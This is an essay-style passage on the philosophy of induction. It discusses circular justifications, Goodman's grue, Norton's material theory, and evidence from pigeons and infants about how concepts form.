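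Alston reached a similar conclusion by considering what happens if people demand more. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies a man in believing that there is a tree only if he is also justified in believing that perception is reliable. If the experience was not enough without a justified belief in its reliability, it seems arbitrary to accept the experience and the belief about perception together without a justified belief that this combination is reliable. The same goes for each larger combination. Like Hume's regress of doubts, this regress has no natural end, but Alston uses it against the demand that generates it. He asks why, if people must at some point be justified without having certified their method, they cannot be justified that way at the outset.

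Reliabilists have difficulty deciding which method a person is using. A woman who expects the next loaf to nourish her is generalising, but she is also generalising about food and, more narrowly, about loaves from her usual baker. These methods may differ in reliability. In Valaris's example, Tom takes Bob's spots for a "demon's mark" and correctly infers that Bob will soon die. Expecting people with those spots to die is a reliable method, but trusting demon theories is not, so a reliabilist can call Tom's belief justified or unjustified depending on how she describes his method. The rule-circular argument has the same problem, because if "induction" includes projecting strange properties like Goodman's "grue", it is not a reliable method.

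### A bad rule that supports itself

Salmon objected that a bad rule can support itself just as well. His example was counter-induction, which is how Ben predicted loaves. After ten good loaves, Ben has been wrong ten times. By his own rule, he should expect his next prediction to be unlike these, so he concludes that it will be right. Ann, who always predicted more of the same, has been right ten times and concludes, by an argument of the same form, that she will be right again.

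The table compares what each of them should expect on two series of loaves.

| Loaves so far | Ann's record | Ann's next prediction, by her own rule | Ben's record | Ben's next prediction, by his own rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All good | Always right | Right | Always wrong | Right |
| Alternately good and bad | Always wrong | Wrong | Always right | Wrong |

So Ann's rule supports itself only when it has been working, and Ben's only when it has been failing. When good and bad loaves alternate, both of them have conflicting expectations. If the last loaf was good, Ann expects the next one to be good, but she also expects to be wrong about it.

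This is a real difference between the rules, since Ann's could have failed its own test and did not. In *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles* (1985), Alston makes a similar point about our faculties. He thinks it is significant that people have not discovered, by using their senses and memories, that these are untrustworthy, since they might have done so, but this will not persuade Ben.

Papineau answers that he never meant the argument to persuade a sceptic, or anyone else who does not already make inductions. He is addressing people who make inductions and wonder whether the resulting beliefs are knowledge. Alston likewise thought that a circular argument could not convince someone who had completely stopped relying on perception, but that it could help someone in Descartes's position, who still relies on his senses while wondering whether he has adequate reason to.

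But Ben could reassure himself in the same way. A reliabilist will say that Ann's belief in her rule is justified and Ben's is not, because only her rule is reliable. That may well be true, but the difference then comes from the rule's reliability, not from its support for itself. The argument doesn't help someone who wants to know whether she is more like Ann or Ben. Alston later admitted this. In a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he says that people could defend crystal-ball gazing in the same way, by showing that if it is reliable, its record will confirm this, and he calls this offering "a stone instead of bread".

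### Carroll's Tortoise

It might seem that people should therefore rely only on deduction. But in 1895 Lewis Carroll, who was a logician as well as a children's author, published a short dialogue called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which suggests that deduction has the same problem. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
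- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal, and he challenges Achilles to force him to by logic. Achilles asks him to accept a further claim, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise lets Achilles write this down and now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. So Achilles asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later they have written down a thousand and one steps.

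Achilles' mistake is to treat the rule of inference as one more premise. The Tortoise cannot draw the conclusion just by accepting more premises. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that reasoning in the strict sense requires a person to grasp that her premises support her conclusion. If grasping this means believing a further premise, she will always need another one, as the Tortoise does. Grasping it has to be something more like being ready to draw the conclusion.

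The British philosopher Susan Haack argued in 1976 that deduction has its own version of the counter-inductivist. Modus ponens is the rule that lets people infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p". Someone might defend it by supposing that "if p then q" and "p" are both true. Then if "p" is true, "q" is true, and "p" is true, so "q" is true. The last step uses modus ponens, the rule being defended.

Haack gave the name modus morons to the invalid rule that infers "p" from "if p then q" and "q". By this rule, if rain always makes the streets wet and the streets are wet, it must have rained, even if somebody has just hosed them down. Its users can defend it too. Suppose that "if p then q" and "q" are both true. Then if "p" is true, "q" is true. But "q" is true, so, by modus morons, "p" is true.

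Using induction to defend deduction, or deduction to defend induction, does not obviously help. An inductive defence of deduction seems too weak, since it could show at most that valid arguments have usually worked. A deductive defence of induction seems too strong, since inductions with true premises sometimes have false conclusions. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) argues that people can still justify induction deductively relative to one aim, and deduction inductively relative to another, without circularity. But the paper does not claim to justify both at once, so it does not help someone who doubts both.

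### What follows if deduction is no better off

Reid drew a similar parallel against sceptics who trusted reason but not the senses. He asked why he should believe one faculty more than the other when "they came both out of the same shop". Alston develops this into a dilemma, arguing that a sceptic who doubts every faculty can no longer argue for anything, while one who doubts only some needs a reason to treat them differently. The lack of a non-circular defence is not such a reason, because the faculties she trusts lack one too.

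This counts against anyone who accepts deduction but rejects induction on the grounds that its only defence is circular. Alston adds that people could not prove their basic faculties reliable even if those faculties were perfectly reliable. The lack of a proof is therefore no evidence for or against their reliability.

But someone may have other reasons to worry more about induction than about deduction. People can conceive of a change in the course of nature, as Hume pointed out, but hardly anyone can make sense of a world in which modus ponens leads from truths to a falsehood. The comparison with deduction shows that circularity alone does not make induction worse, but it does not give the woman a reason to think that induction works in her world.

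Someone who doubts all reasoning can agree that deduction and induction are in the same position and conclude that both are doubtful. Like reason's enemy in Hume's image of the queen and the document, she can borrow deduction from her opponents to argue this. But she still needs the premise that a method gives no knowledge until someone has certified it without using it. Most people are surer that they can know things by modus ponens than they are of any general principle about certification, so they have some reason to reject that premise.

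### Whether this makes knowledge too easy

The American philosopher Richard Fumerton thinks it obvious that nobody can use perception to justify the reliability of perception, or induction to justify the reliability of induction. In 1995 he called such attempts "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". Since reliabilists have to allow them, he concluded that reliabilism is false.

Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable petrol gauge, and she believes whatever it shows, though she does not know that it is reliable. Each time she looks, she forms a belief such as "The gauge reads full, and the tank is full." After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is always right. Every step uses a reliable process, so a reliabilist seems to have to say that she now knows the gauge is reliable. But she has never checked it against anything else, and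 she would have reached the same conclusion if it had been stuck on "full".

To rule this out, one could say that people can get knowledge from a source only if they *first* know that it is reliable. But they can presumably learn that a source is reliable only by first knowing that some of its results are true. If both claims hold, nobody can know anything. This is Sextus's problem of the criterion. In "Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?" (2003), van Cleve rejects the first claim and accepts that knowledge is easy.

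We may be able to object to Roxanne without going this far. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Roxanne fails this test because she would have trusted a broken gauge. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that perception may pass the test. If our eyes misled us at random, we would keep contradicting ourselves and probably notice.

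Induction passes this test for the past but not for the future. If inductions had always gone wrong at random, people would have found loaves poisonous that they expected to be wholesome, and they would not now think induction reliable. So the record of induction is a proper check on its reliability, unlike Roxanne's. But if induction were going to stop working tomorrow, everybody today would still believe in it. The same is true of almost any belief about the future, including well-founded ones, which is a reason to doubt that knowledge always requires passing this test. Still, the test shows that people can check the past successes of induction without circularity, and that harmful circularity arises only when they extend those successes to cases they have not seen.

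Michael Bergmann suggests that a circular argument for trusting a source of belief is harmless as long as nobody doubts that source. Someone who seriously doubts his colour vision, for example, cannot use it to restore his confidence in it. That seems right, but it does not explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, since she never doubted her gauge.

Disagreement raises a further difficulty. In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva (2016) describe two women looking at a lake. Susan believes there is a lake. Sally believes there is no lake and that she is in a simulated world, although she always acts as if the lake were there. Susan defends her way of forming beliefs by pointing to its record of success, as Alston would allow. But Sally can do the same, since by her own account she has been right every time she judged that there was no lake. Susan realises this and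 becomes less sure that her senses are reliable.

Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame Susan for not believing the conclusion of her argument. But they also think that people deserve blame if they believe they have a good justification for something and still don't believe it. If Susan's argument justifies her in believing its conclusion, and she justifiably thinks so, she both does and does not deserve blame. Lynch and Silva suggest that the mistake is to think that circular arguments can justify anything.

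Alston held that someone can be justified in believing that perception is reliable without being justified in believing that she *is* justified. So he could reply that Sally's argument takes away only Susan's confidence in her own argument and leaves her justification intact. But this would not reassure Susan, who wanted to know which of them was right.

### Whether people need access to their justification

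Much of this dispute depends on whether a justification has to be available to the person who has it. Internalists say that it must be, while externalists, such as reliabilists, say that it need not be. Papineau doubts that examples will settle this, because people's intuitions about them support both sides. Tom's belief about Bob seems unjustified even though Tom bases it on a reliable sign, while Smithies's toddler seems to know who is at the door even though she could not defend her belief.

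Papineau would rather ask what people need the concept of knowledge for. This is a good question to ask, but the answer may not favour reliabilism as clearly as he thinks. Someone who wants to avoid error needs reliable methods, whether or not she can defend them. But someone choosing between methods can only go by the reasons she has. Lynch and Silva add that people who must decide things together need to be able to offer one another reasons. So there may be two useful concepts here, one of having reliable methods and one of having reasons to offer, and the sceptic's argument would then have to show that *knowledge* requires the second.

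She would also have to say how much has to be available. Alston considers the most demanding answer, which he calls full reflective justification. On this standard, a person has to show that each belief is justified, then do the same for every premise she used, and so on. Someone who defends perception by its record must also defend the perceptual beliefs in that record. That requires a principle about when such beliefs are justified, and Alston thinks the principle can be defended only by claiming that perception is reliable. Because this is the conclusion the argument was meant to establish, the argument becomes premise-circular. Alston concludes that no belief can meet the standard. A sceptic who relies on it therefore has to explain why anyone should think knowledge requires it, and she cannot defend her explanation to that standard either.

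A more modest requirement is that people should be able to say what their evidence is, without having to prove that it is good evidence. The woman can meet this requirement by mentioning the loaves she has eaten, but a plover cannot. Carroll's dialogue gives some support to requiring no more than this, since even in a deduction nobody can turn the support that premises give a conclusion into another premise. But Ben can mention the same loaves. To say why Ann's belief about the next loaf is justified and his is not, a modest internalist also has to explain what makes those loaves evidence for her conclusion and not for his.

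## The view that particular facts, and not general rules, support inductions

Ann and Ben draw opposite conclusions from the same loaves. Goodman's best-known example, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), shows that an inference needs more than the right form to be a good one, so form alone cannot make Ann's inference better than Ben's.

### Green and grue

Goodman made up the word "grue". To define it, pick a future time, say midnight tonight. A thing is grue if someone examines it before midnight and it is green, or if nobody examines it before midnight and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. Now compare two inductions:

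- Every emerald examined so far has been green, so all emeralds are green.
- Every emerald examined so far has been grue, so all emeralds are grue.

The inductions to "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have true premises, the same form and the same emeralds as evidence, but their conclusions conflict. If all emeralds are green, one dug up tomorrow will be green, and if all are grue, it will be blue. This does not require any emerald to change colour at midnight, because those still in the ground could have been blue all along. If "red" replaced "blue" in the definition of "grue", someone could use the same evidence to predict red emeralds.

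A deduction such as "All A are B, and this is A, so this is B" is valid whatever A and B stand for, but nobody can identify good inductions by their form alone.

One objection is that the definition of "grue" includes a time, while the definition of "green" does not. Goodman replied with another word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before midnight and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to include a time in their definition of "green", because they would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before midnight and bleen otherwise.

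Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used these words. They have made many predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. When two inductions conflict in this way, he thought people should prefer the one with the better entrenched word.

Goodman's advice gives the right answer about emeralds, but it relies on which words people have used in the past. It helps to explain why people expect green emeralds, but gives no reason to think that predictions made with those words will be correct tomorrow. A community that had always made predictions with "grue" could follow the same advice and expect blue emeralds. Goodman accepted this because he thought that justifying induction meant bringing general rules and accepted inferences into agreement. BonJour's objection to Strawson, that people want to know whether their conclusions are likely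 to be true, applies to Goodman too.

The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. But to use his suggestion as a rule, we would need a general account of natural kinds. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, points out that no such account exists, and that scientists learn what the kinds are from their best current theories.

### Facts in place of rules

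John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, concludes that there are no universal rules of induction. On what he calls the material theory, facts about the subject matter license each induction. His main example compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemists trust the inference about bismuth after measuring a few samples because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally agree in their physical properties. Nobody should trust the inference about wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill had asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation when thousands are sometimes too few, and said that anyone who could answer this "knows more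 of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients". Norton answers that the background facts differ from case to case.

In a summary of his later work, Norton (2025) gives the example of Marie Curie, who prepared a single sample of radium chloride and inferred that the crystals of every other sample would be like those in hers. The rule "some A are B, so all A are B" would also have justified many silly conclusions from that sample, such as that all radium chloride is in Paris. Curie could generalise about the crystals because nineteenth-century scientists had learned a good deal about how crystalline substances behave.

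The theory applies to emeralds in much the same way. Their colour comes from traces of metals such as chromium and, as far as anyone knows, does not depend on when somebody first looks at them. So the known facts support the conclusion that all emeralds are green, but not that all are grue.

Norton thinks that any single general assumption meant to replace all these facts will be either too vague to support any induction or specific enough to be false somewhere. Nature is uniform in some respects and not in others, and saying which ones means stating particular laws. Strasser (2026), in *What a Theory of Induction Could Be*, takes Goodman's riddle to pose much the same dilemma but thinks there is a way out. Strasser assumes, roughly, that the universe has chancy laws that stay the same over time, and proves that some reasonable inductions follow. To keep "grue" from causing trouble, Strasser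 treats basic observations as readings of a sensor, which can be the same or different at different times in a physically meaningful way. This may answer Goodman, but Strasser does not try to justify the assumption itself, so Hume's question remains.

### Whether Hume's circle can be stated without rules

Norton thinks the material theory also answers Hume. Anyone who believes in a universal rule of induction has to justify it. She argues in a circle if she uses the rule itself, and any other rule she uses needs its own justification. She might defend "expect more of the same" by saying that its reliability best explains its successes, and then defend inference to the best explanation by saying that it has passed severe tests. By then she has few other rules left to use, and each step is less convincing than the one before.

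If there are no universal rules of induction, a scientist who makes an induction has no such rule to justify. She does need to show that the fact that supports her induction is true, and she needs other inductions for that, which depend on further facts. But Norton thinks this is just ordinary science. For example, samples of an element have the same properties because they consist of the same kind of atoms in the same arrangement. Chemists and physicists know this from experiments on elements and atoms, and they can give the evidence for each of those results.

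The American philosopher Elliott Sober came close to this view in 1988. Norton (2013), in *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction*, quotes him as saying that people rely on an additional assumption when they predict the sunrise and when they expect bread to nourish them. Sober emphasised that the assumption generally differs from case to case. Hume had written as if every induction relied on the same assumption, the Uniformity Principle. The British philosopher Samir Okasha asked in the title of a 2005 paper whether Hume's argument rests on a "quantifier-shift fallacy", which is the mistake of inferring "there is some presupposition that every induction has" from "every induction has some presupposition". The same mistake would lead from "everyone has a mother" to "someone is everyone's mother".

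If Hume made this mistake, correcting it does little to answer the sceptic, who can raise Hume's dilemma about each assumption separately. For example, nobody can prove a priori that elements are uniform, and nobody has observed all their samples. Sober concluded that Hume's argument fails but that its sceptical conclusion stands, because present observations support a prediction only in combination with some further assumption about the world.

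### Support that runs in many directions

In 2003 Norton suggested that the chain of supporting facts might end in brute facts of experience. Okasha objected that this contradicts Norton's theory, which holds that every induction needs a further fact to license it. If the chain ended in brute facts, they would have to support conclusions about unobserved things on their own.

Norton's later answer, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), is that the claims of a mature science support one another in many directions, so the chain of support does not have to end in a foundation. He thinks people who imagine a regress picture science as a tower, in which each stone rests only on the stones below it. He compares science to an arch, whose two sides hold each other up.

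One of his examples is the dating of old objects. Living things take in radioactive carbon until they die, and it decays at a steady rate, so the amount left in a piece of wood or cloth shows roughly how old it is. Historians can also date some of these objects from written records and by other traditional methods. Researchers use each method to check and calibrate the other, so neither is the foundation, and their agreement makes both more trustworthy.

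Newton's work on gravity has the same structure. Astronomers have recorded only a limited number of a planet's positions, and infinitely many curves pass close to all of them. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the sun, the planet's orbit must be an ellipse, so astronomers can use the law to choose the curve. But the ellipse is also evidence for the law. Suppose gravity weakens as 1/*r*ⁿ, where *r* is the distance from the sun. Newton showed that on a nearly circular orbit the angle between the planet's farthest and nearest points is 180°/√(3 − *n*). If *n* is 2, this is exactly 180 degrees, and the planet keeps retracing the same ellipse. If *n* were 2.01, the farthest point would move by about 1.8 degrees on each orbit, and after a hundred orbits it would be roughly where the nearest point used to be. Since the planets' orbits stay almost fixed, *n* must be extremely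 close to 2.

Norton thinks that hypotheses in science work like the wooden frame that holds up an arch until all its stones are in place and is then removed. Scientists assume a general claim that nobody has yet supported and use it to license inductions. This creates what he calls an inductive debt. They must then find independent evidence for the claim or give up the inductions.

The ancient astronomer Ptolemy worked out the distances of the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them were packed together without gaps. Nobody found independent support for this assumption, and astronomers abandoned it along with his distances. Copernicus assumed that the planets go round the sun, which also let astronomers calculate their distances. Newton's mechanics later supported this assumption, and Copernicus's astronomy in turn helped support Newton's mechanics.

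### The first induction

At a symposium in 2008, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and John Worrall argued that a version of Hume's problem still affects the material theory. Norton now says that they were right about the theory as he first stated it, and that he developed his account of mutual support in response.

Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, considers a person who is about to acquire her first piece of inductive knowledge. She knows only what she has observed, whatever she can deduce from it, and perhaps some a priori truths. According to Norton, learning something by induction requires already knowing a fact that licenses the induction. But every licensing fact in Norton's examples is one that people learned by induction, so she would already need inductive knowledge to acquire her first piece of it.

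Norton replies that there may never have been such a moment. Kelly had joked to him that the problem is like the chicken and the egg, and Norton points out that if we trace chickens back far enough, we find animals less and less like chickens rather than a first chicken. Early humans may similarly have had a mixture of hunches, hearsay and memories long before anyone distinguished induction from other ways of forming beliefs. Norton also doubts that anyone can know even that a ball is red without some general knowledge about balls and colours. Kelly finds it unclear which generalisations this would require.

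The historical reply seems fair, but Kelly's question does not really depend on history. We can ask what supports our general beliefs today if we set aside everything people learned by induction. Norton answers that general hypotheses can come first and receive their support later. This explains how an inquiry can begin, but the evidence that later supports a hypothesis comes from inductions that depend on other general claims, many of which also began as hypotheses. If the result amounts to knowledge, it must be because claims that support one another so extensively are likely to be true.

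Kelly also doubts that every good induction depends on local facts. He cites Marc Lange, who found cases in astronomy and ecology where scientists with hardly any relevant theory were right to generalise from the patterns they observed. In 2015 Richard Dawid argued that the material theory rules out another induction that seems good. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton against Dawid, but grants that such cases are the natural place to attack the theory.

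### Whether people have to know the facts

The woman with the loaf probably knows little about starch or digestion. In 2003 Norton wrote that the relevant facts justify an induction "whether the inducing scientist is aware of them or not", but also that to learn a fact by induction we must already know another fact. Skeels argues in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that these are two different theories and that neither solves Hume's problem.

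If the facts can justify an induction without being known, someone who believes in universal rules can likewise say that "expect more of the same" is justified because the world is regular enough for it to work, whether or not anybody knows this. This is van Cleve's reliabilist defence of induction, and it does not depend on the material theory. It also does not help the woman decide which inductions to make. But if she has to know the facts, Kelly's problem returns.

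Norton responds that his theory is about logic, not belief. It concerns when some propositions support others, and this support, like the validity of a deduction, does not depend on who believes the premises. He says he leaves the consequences for belief to others because he finds the epistemologists' framework too vague for rigorous analysis.

This is consistent, but it limits the theory as a reply to the sceptical argument, which concludes that people lack knowledge. If Norton is right, the fact that past loaves nourished a person supports the claim that the next one will, given certain facts about food. The sceptic can agree and ask how the person knows those facts.

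### Rules that remain

Other critics, including two whose replies appeared alongside Kelly's, think that Norton still needs universal rules. Peter Achinstein defended Newton and Mill, who had both laid down general rules of induction, and Worrall called his paper *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*.

One way to keep universal rules is to add the fact that supports an induction to its premises. If all samples of an element melt at the same temperature, and this sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, it follows by deduction that all bismuth does. The argument then uses only rules of deduction, and the sceptic's question is about the added premise.

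Norton rejects this reading because the facts he has in mind are usually qualified by the word "generally". Sulphur, for example, has several solid forms with different melting points. So even with the fact about elements as a premise, the conclusion about bismuth could be false, and the inference is still an induction.

But this makes it harder to avoid a rule. Norton says that a fact of the form "generally, such and such" licenses the inference to "such and such". This looks like a universal pattern of inference, close to the statistical syllogism that Williams and Stove relied on, and someone could ask what justifies it. Norton could answer that "generally" means something different in chemistry and in medicine, and that nobody can say how much to trust such an inference without knowing the subject. The strength of the inference does depend on the subject, but it is less clear that the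 pattern does, since in every subject people go from what generally happens to what will happen in a particular case.

The philosopher William Peden has suggested that Norton should accept the statistical syllogism and combine it with Williams and Stove's argument. Norton fears that this would create more problems than it solves.

### Whether mutual support can single out the truth

Any set of claims that support one another contains circles. Norton says a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves open which of several claims is right. Rules that justify themselves fail this test, because bad rules such as Ben's can also justify themselves.

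Norton argues that rivalries between sciences do not last, even if each science is a system of claims that support one another. He accepts that a conspiracy theorist has such a system, in which a lack of evidence for a plot counts as a sign of how well the plotters have covered it up. But according to the material theory, the more facts people have established, the more they can infer. So if new evidence gives one theory a small advantage, its supporters can infer more, while its rival's supporters can infer less.

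Norton illustrates this with Darwin, who explained the webbed feet of some land-dwelling geese by their descent from geese that swam. Those who thought that each species had been created separately could only say that the designer had chosen to give them webbed feet. Each case like this made natural selection more credible and separate creation more arbitrary. The dispute over dowsing, the practice of looking for water or metals with a stick, ended in the same way after about four centuries.

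In a 2026 reply to critics, Norton also points to the stability of mature sciences. He argues that if a science contained an arbitrary, unsupported claim, ambitious scientists would have every reason to find it and build a rival on it. He thinks that a science's having withstood this for a long time is powerful evidence that it contains no such claims. This seems reasonable, but it is an induction from the science's record.

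Goodman's riddle is a harder case. In a rival science, every law of physics and chemistry could hold only until midnight tonight, with some other law holding afterwards. Under these laws, emeralds first examined tomorrow will be blue, and the facts about crystals that support this prediction have the same time limit. The rival science's claims support one another as well as those of ordinary science do, because every observation so far fits both.

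Norton holds that two sciences that really disagree must differ about something observable, and that evidence will eventually decide between them. These two do differ, and anyone who looks at a new emerald tomorrow will be able to tell which is wrong. But his argument about rivalries applies only once one side has gained an advantage, and neither can gain one before midnight. He could reply that nobody has proposed such a science and no scientist has any use for it. That is true, but it only explains why people ignore such a science, much as Goodman's appeal to entrenchment does.

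So by Norton's own test, the mutual support of ordinary science does not determine what will happen tomorrow. His more modest fallback position is that if the material theory does not stop the regress, "it fares no worse than all the other accounts".

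## Whether observation can give us concepts without reason

Goodman's prediction of blue emeralds depends on a strange category, so a sceptic may ask where people's ordinary categories come from. In step 2 of her argument, she claims that to form the concept "bread", someone has to choose which similarities matter, and in step 4 she adds that this takes reason. Empiricists traditionally replied that it takes only experience and a few simple mental operations.

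### Locke's abstraction and Hume's copies

Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), explained general ideas as particular ideas with something left out. A small child starts with ideas of her nurse and her mother. When she meets other people who resemble them, she leaves out whatever is unique to each and keeps what they share, which becomes her idea of a human being. Locke called this the mind's "power to abstract its ideas", and thought that animals lack it.

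A general idea of a triangle would have to leave out whether the sides are equal. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley said he could form no such idea, and Hume agreed, because he thought that ideas are copies of impressions and so are just as particular. On Hume's account, a general concept is a particular idea plus a habit. Someone thinking about triangles in general pictures one triangle, and the word "triangle" makes her ready to think of others. If she pictures an equilateral triangle and is about to conclude that all triangles have equal angles, a long thin one comes to mind and stops her.

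A worse problem for Locke's account is that the nurse and the mother are also alike in being indoors and bigger than the child. To keep only their human shape, the child must already pick it out as the likeness that matters, which is the sorting Locke was trying to explain. Kant's account of how people form the concept of a tree raises the same question.

The British philosopher Peter Geach added an objection in *Mental Acts* (1957). A ripe tomato is red and coloured, but it doesn't have one visible feature that makes it red and another that makes it coloured. So a child could not acquire the two concepts by attending to separate features. For the concepts "not" and "or", there is no visible feature to attend to.

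Hume's account avoids part of this trouble. The child does not have to identify what her nurse and mother have in common, as long as they strike her as alike. But Hume has to assume that people find some things more alike than others. He came close to admitting this when he allowed that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. The man could do so only if he already ordered the other shades by likeness.

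### Quine's inborn sense of similarity

Quine accepted that assumption. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes a 1969 passage in which he argued that some standard of similarity must be innate, since otherwise "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different". An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such tendency it could never acquire a habit, because it could not treat a new case as similar to an old one.

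In another passage, which Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine calls the sense of similarity an animal endowment. He thinks natural selection presumably produced it, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for our simplest expectations to succeed. But he also thinks science gradually replaces our first impressions of likeness with better standards. For example, whales look like fish, but zoologists group them with cows.

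Quine concedes that observation alone cannot give us concepts, because something in the observer selects which likenesses matter. But whatever does this is not reason in the strict sense. A chick that tastes a bitter striped caterpillar and then avoids striped caterpillars has not concluded that stripes are a good guide to taste.

Few people now defend the view that observation alone can give us concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language*, the debate has moved from the "blank slate" to whether learners start with specialised systems for particular subjects or flexible ones they can use for anything.

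### Pigeons that sort photographs

If Quine is right, animals without strict reason should be able to form categories that cover new cases. In 1964 the American psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland tested this with pigeons. They projected hundreds of colour photographs, one at a time, onto the side of a pigeon's chamber. The pigeon could get food by pecking a key only when the photograph contained a person.

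The photographs varied so much that the experimenters could not simply describe what the birds had to look for. The pigeons learned to tell the two sorts apart very quickly, and did just as well with photographs they had never seen. Pigeons can memorise hundreds of individual photographs, so memory could have explained their success if they had been tested only on familiar ones. Researchers looked for simple clues, such as differences in colour or brightness, but found none that explained the result.

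Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) explained why photographs make a better test than the usual coloured shapes. In nature, an animal meets an open-ended series of acorns and things that are not acorns. They doubted that animals always learn distinctions in the same way, though experimenters find this easier to assume.

It is less clear what the pigeons had learned, a point Herbranson et al. (2017) make about experiments with realistic photographs in general. The birds might have been responding to a loose collection of features, such as patches of skin and the outlines of heads. They had also seen people all their lives, so perhaps the training only taught them to use a category they already had. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation of such results, though, because in 1980 Herrnstein and Peter de Villiers found that pigeons could also learn to sort underwater photographs by whether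 they showed fish.

If a concept is a mental category that applies to indefinitely many cases, these pigeons had one, and Locke was wrong about animals. Whether a concept requires more than that is a separate question.

### Infants who find words in a stream of sound

Infants also find patterns without rewards. Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport asked whether eight-month-olds could do this from the order of the syllables alone.

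They made up four nonsense words of three syllables, such as "bidaku" and "padoti". A speech synthesiser repeated them in random order for two minutes, in a monotone and without pauses, at 270 syllables a minute. The infants therefore heard 180 words as one continuous stream. The only clue to where words began was how often one syllable followed another:

probability of Y after X = (number of times XY occurs) / (number of times X occurs).

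The probability of the next syllable given the current one was 1 within a word, because "da" always followed "bi", and about a third between words, because any of three other words might come next.

The researchers then played single strings repeatedly and measured how long each infant looked at a blinking light while listening. Infants often attend longer to something new. In one experiment, 24 infants listened for 7.97 seconds on average to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in an order they had never heard.

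A harder test used strings that the infants had heard, but that spanned the boundary between two words, such as "kupado". Another 24 infants listened for 6.77 seconds to the words and 7.60 seconds to these strings. The differences in both tests were under a second but statistically significant.

The infants may simply have been responding to frequency, since they had heard the words more often than the strings that crossed a word boundary. A follow-up study, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998), made some words more common than others, so that strings across a boundary were as frequent as the rarer words. The infants still told them apart, so they were using the probability that one syllable would follow another.

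Recognising a string one has heard is not enough to have a concept, because a concept also applies to new cases. *Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025) reviews later evidence that infants do go beyond their examples. In a 1999 study by Gary Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds heard strings with a pattern like "ga ti ga" and could then distinguish "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although these syllables were new to them. Infants also generalise more widely after hearing many different examples of a pattern than after hearing a few. Generalising in this way is sensible, but nobody supposes that infants have reasons for doing it.

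Aslin and Saffran also point out that a learner could track infinitely many statistics in any stream of sounds. An infant who tried them all would never finish, so evolution or earlier learning must restrict which ones it considers, which is the same point Quine made.

### Which concepts people are born with

The American psychologist Susan Carey thinks that people begin with more than a sense of similarity. According to Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Carey argues that evolution has given us systems for thinking about objects, agents and numbers. These systems use concepts, such as that of an object that goes on existing when nobody perceives it, which she thinks nobody could build out of sensations.

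One of Carey's main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman. Infants a few months old watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a block behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the hidden block, and sometimes they secretly removed the block and the screen swung all the way back. Infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the block, which suggests that they expected the block to still be there. Carey argues that infants this young have had too little experience to have learned this.

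Number is an example of what she thinks people have to learn. Infants of ten to twelve months who watch someone put crackers into two buckets will crawl to the bucket with more when the choice is one or two, or two or three. They choose at random between two and four. So they seem to keep track of individual things, but only up to about three. They also have a rough sense of larger quantities. Six-month-olds can distinguish 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. Neither ability would let an infant think of exactly seven things.

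On Carey's account, children acquire number concepts by first learning to recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. Asked for one toy, a child of about two and a half may hand over one, but if asked for any other number she will grab a handful. Over the following months she learns "two" and then "three". Eventually she realises that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before it, and she can then understand "seven". Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping.

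The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can acquire a basic concept by learning. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) set out the reasoning:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and test it.
2. To form the hypothesis, the learner must already have any basic concepts it contains.
3. So nobody can learn a basic concept.

Fodor thought that most concepts we express in a single word are basic, so he concluded that they are innate, including concepts of things nobody has invented yet. On his view, people could at most learn combinations such as "purple accordion".

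Carey's account is meant to show that step 1 is wrong, because the child uses "seven" as a placeholder before the word has a meaning she could form hypotheses about. But critics led by the American psychologist Lance Rips pointed out that a child's first few number words would also fit a system that repeats, like the hours on a clock. To arrive at the endless series, she must be disposed to continue the list in one way and not another.

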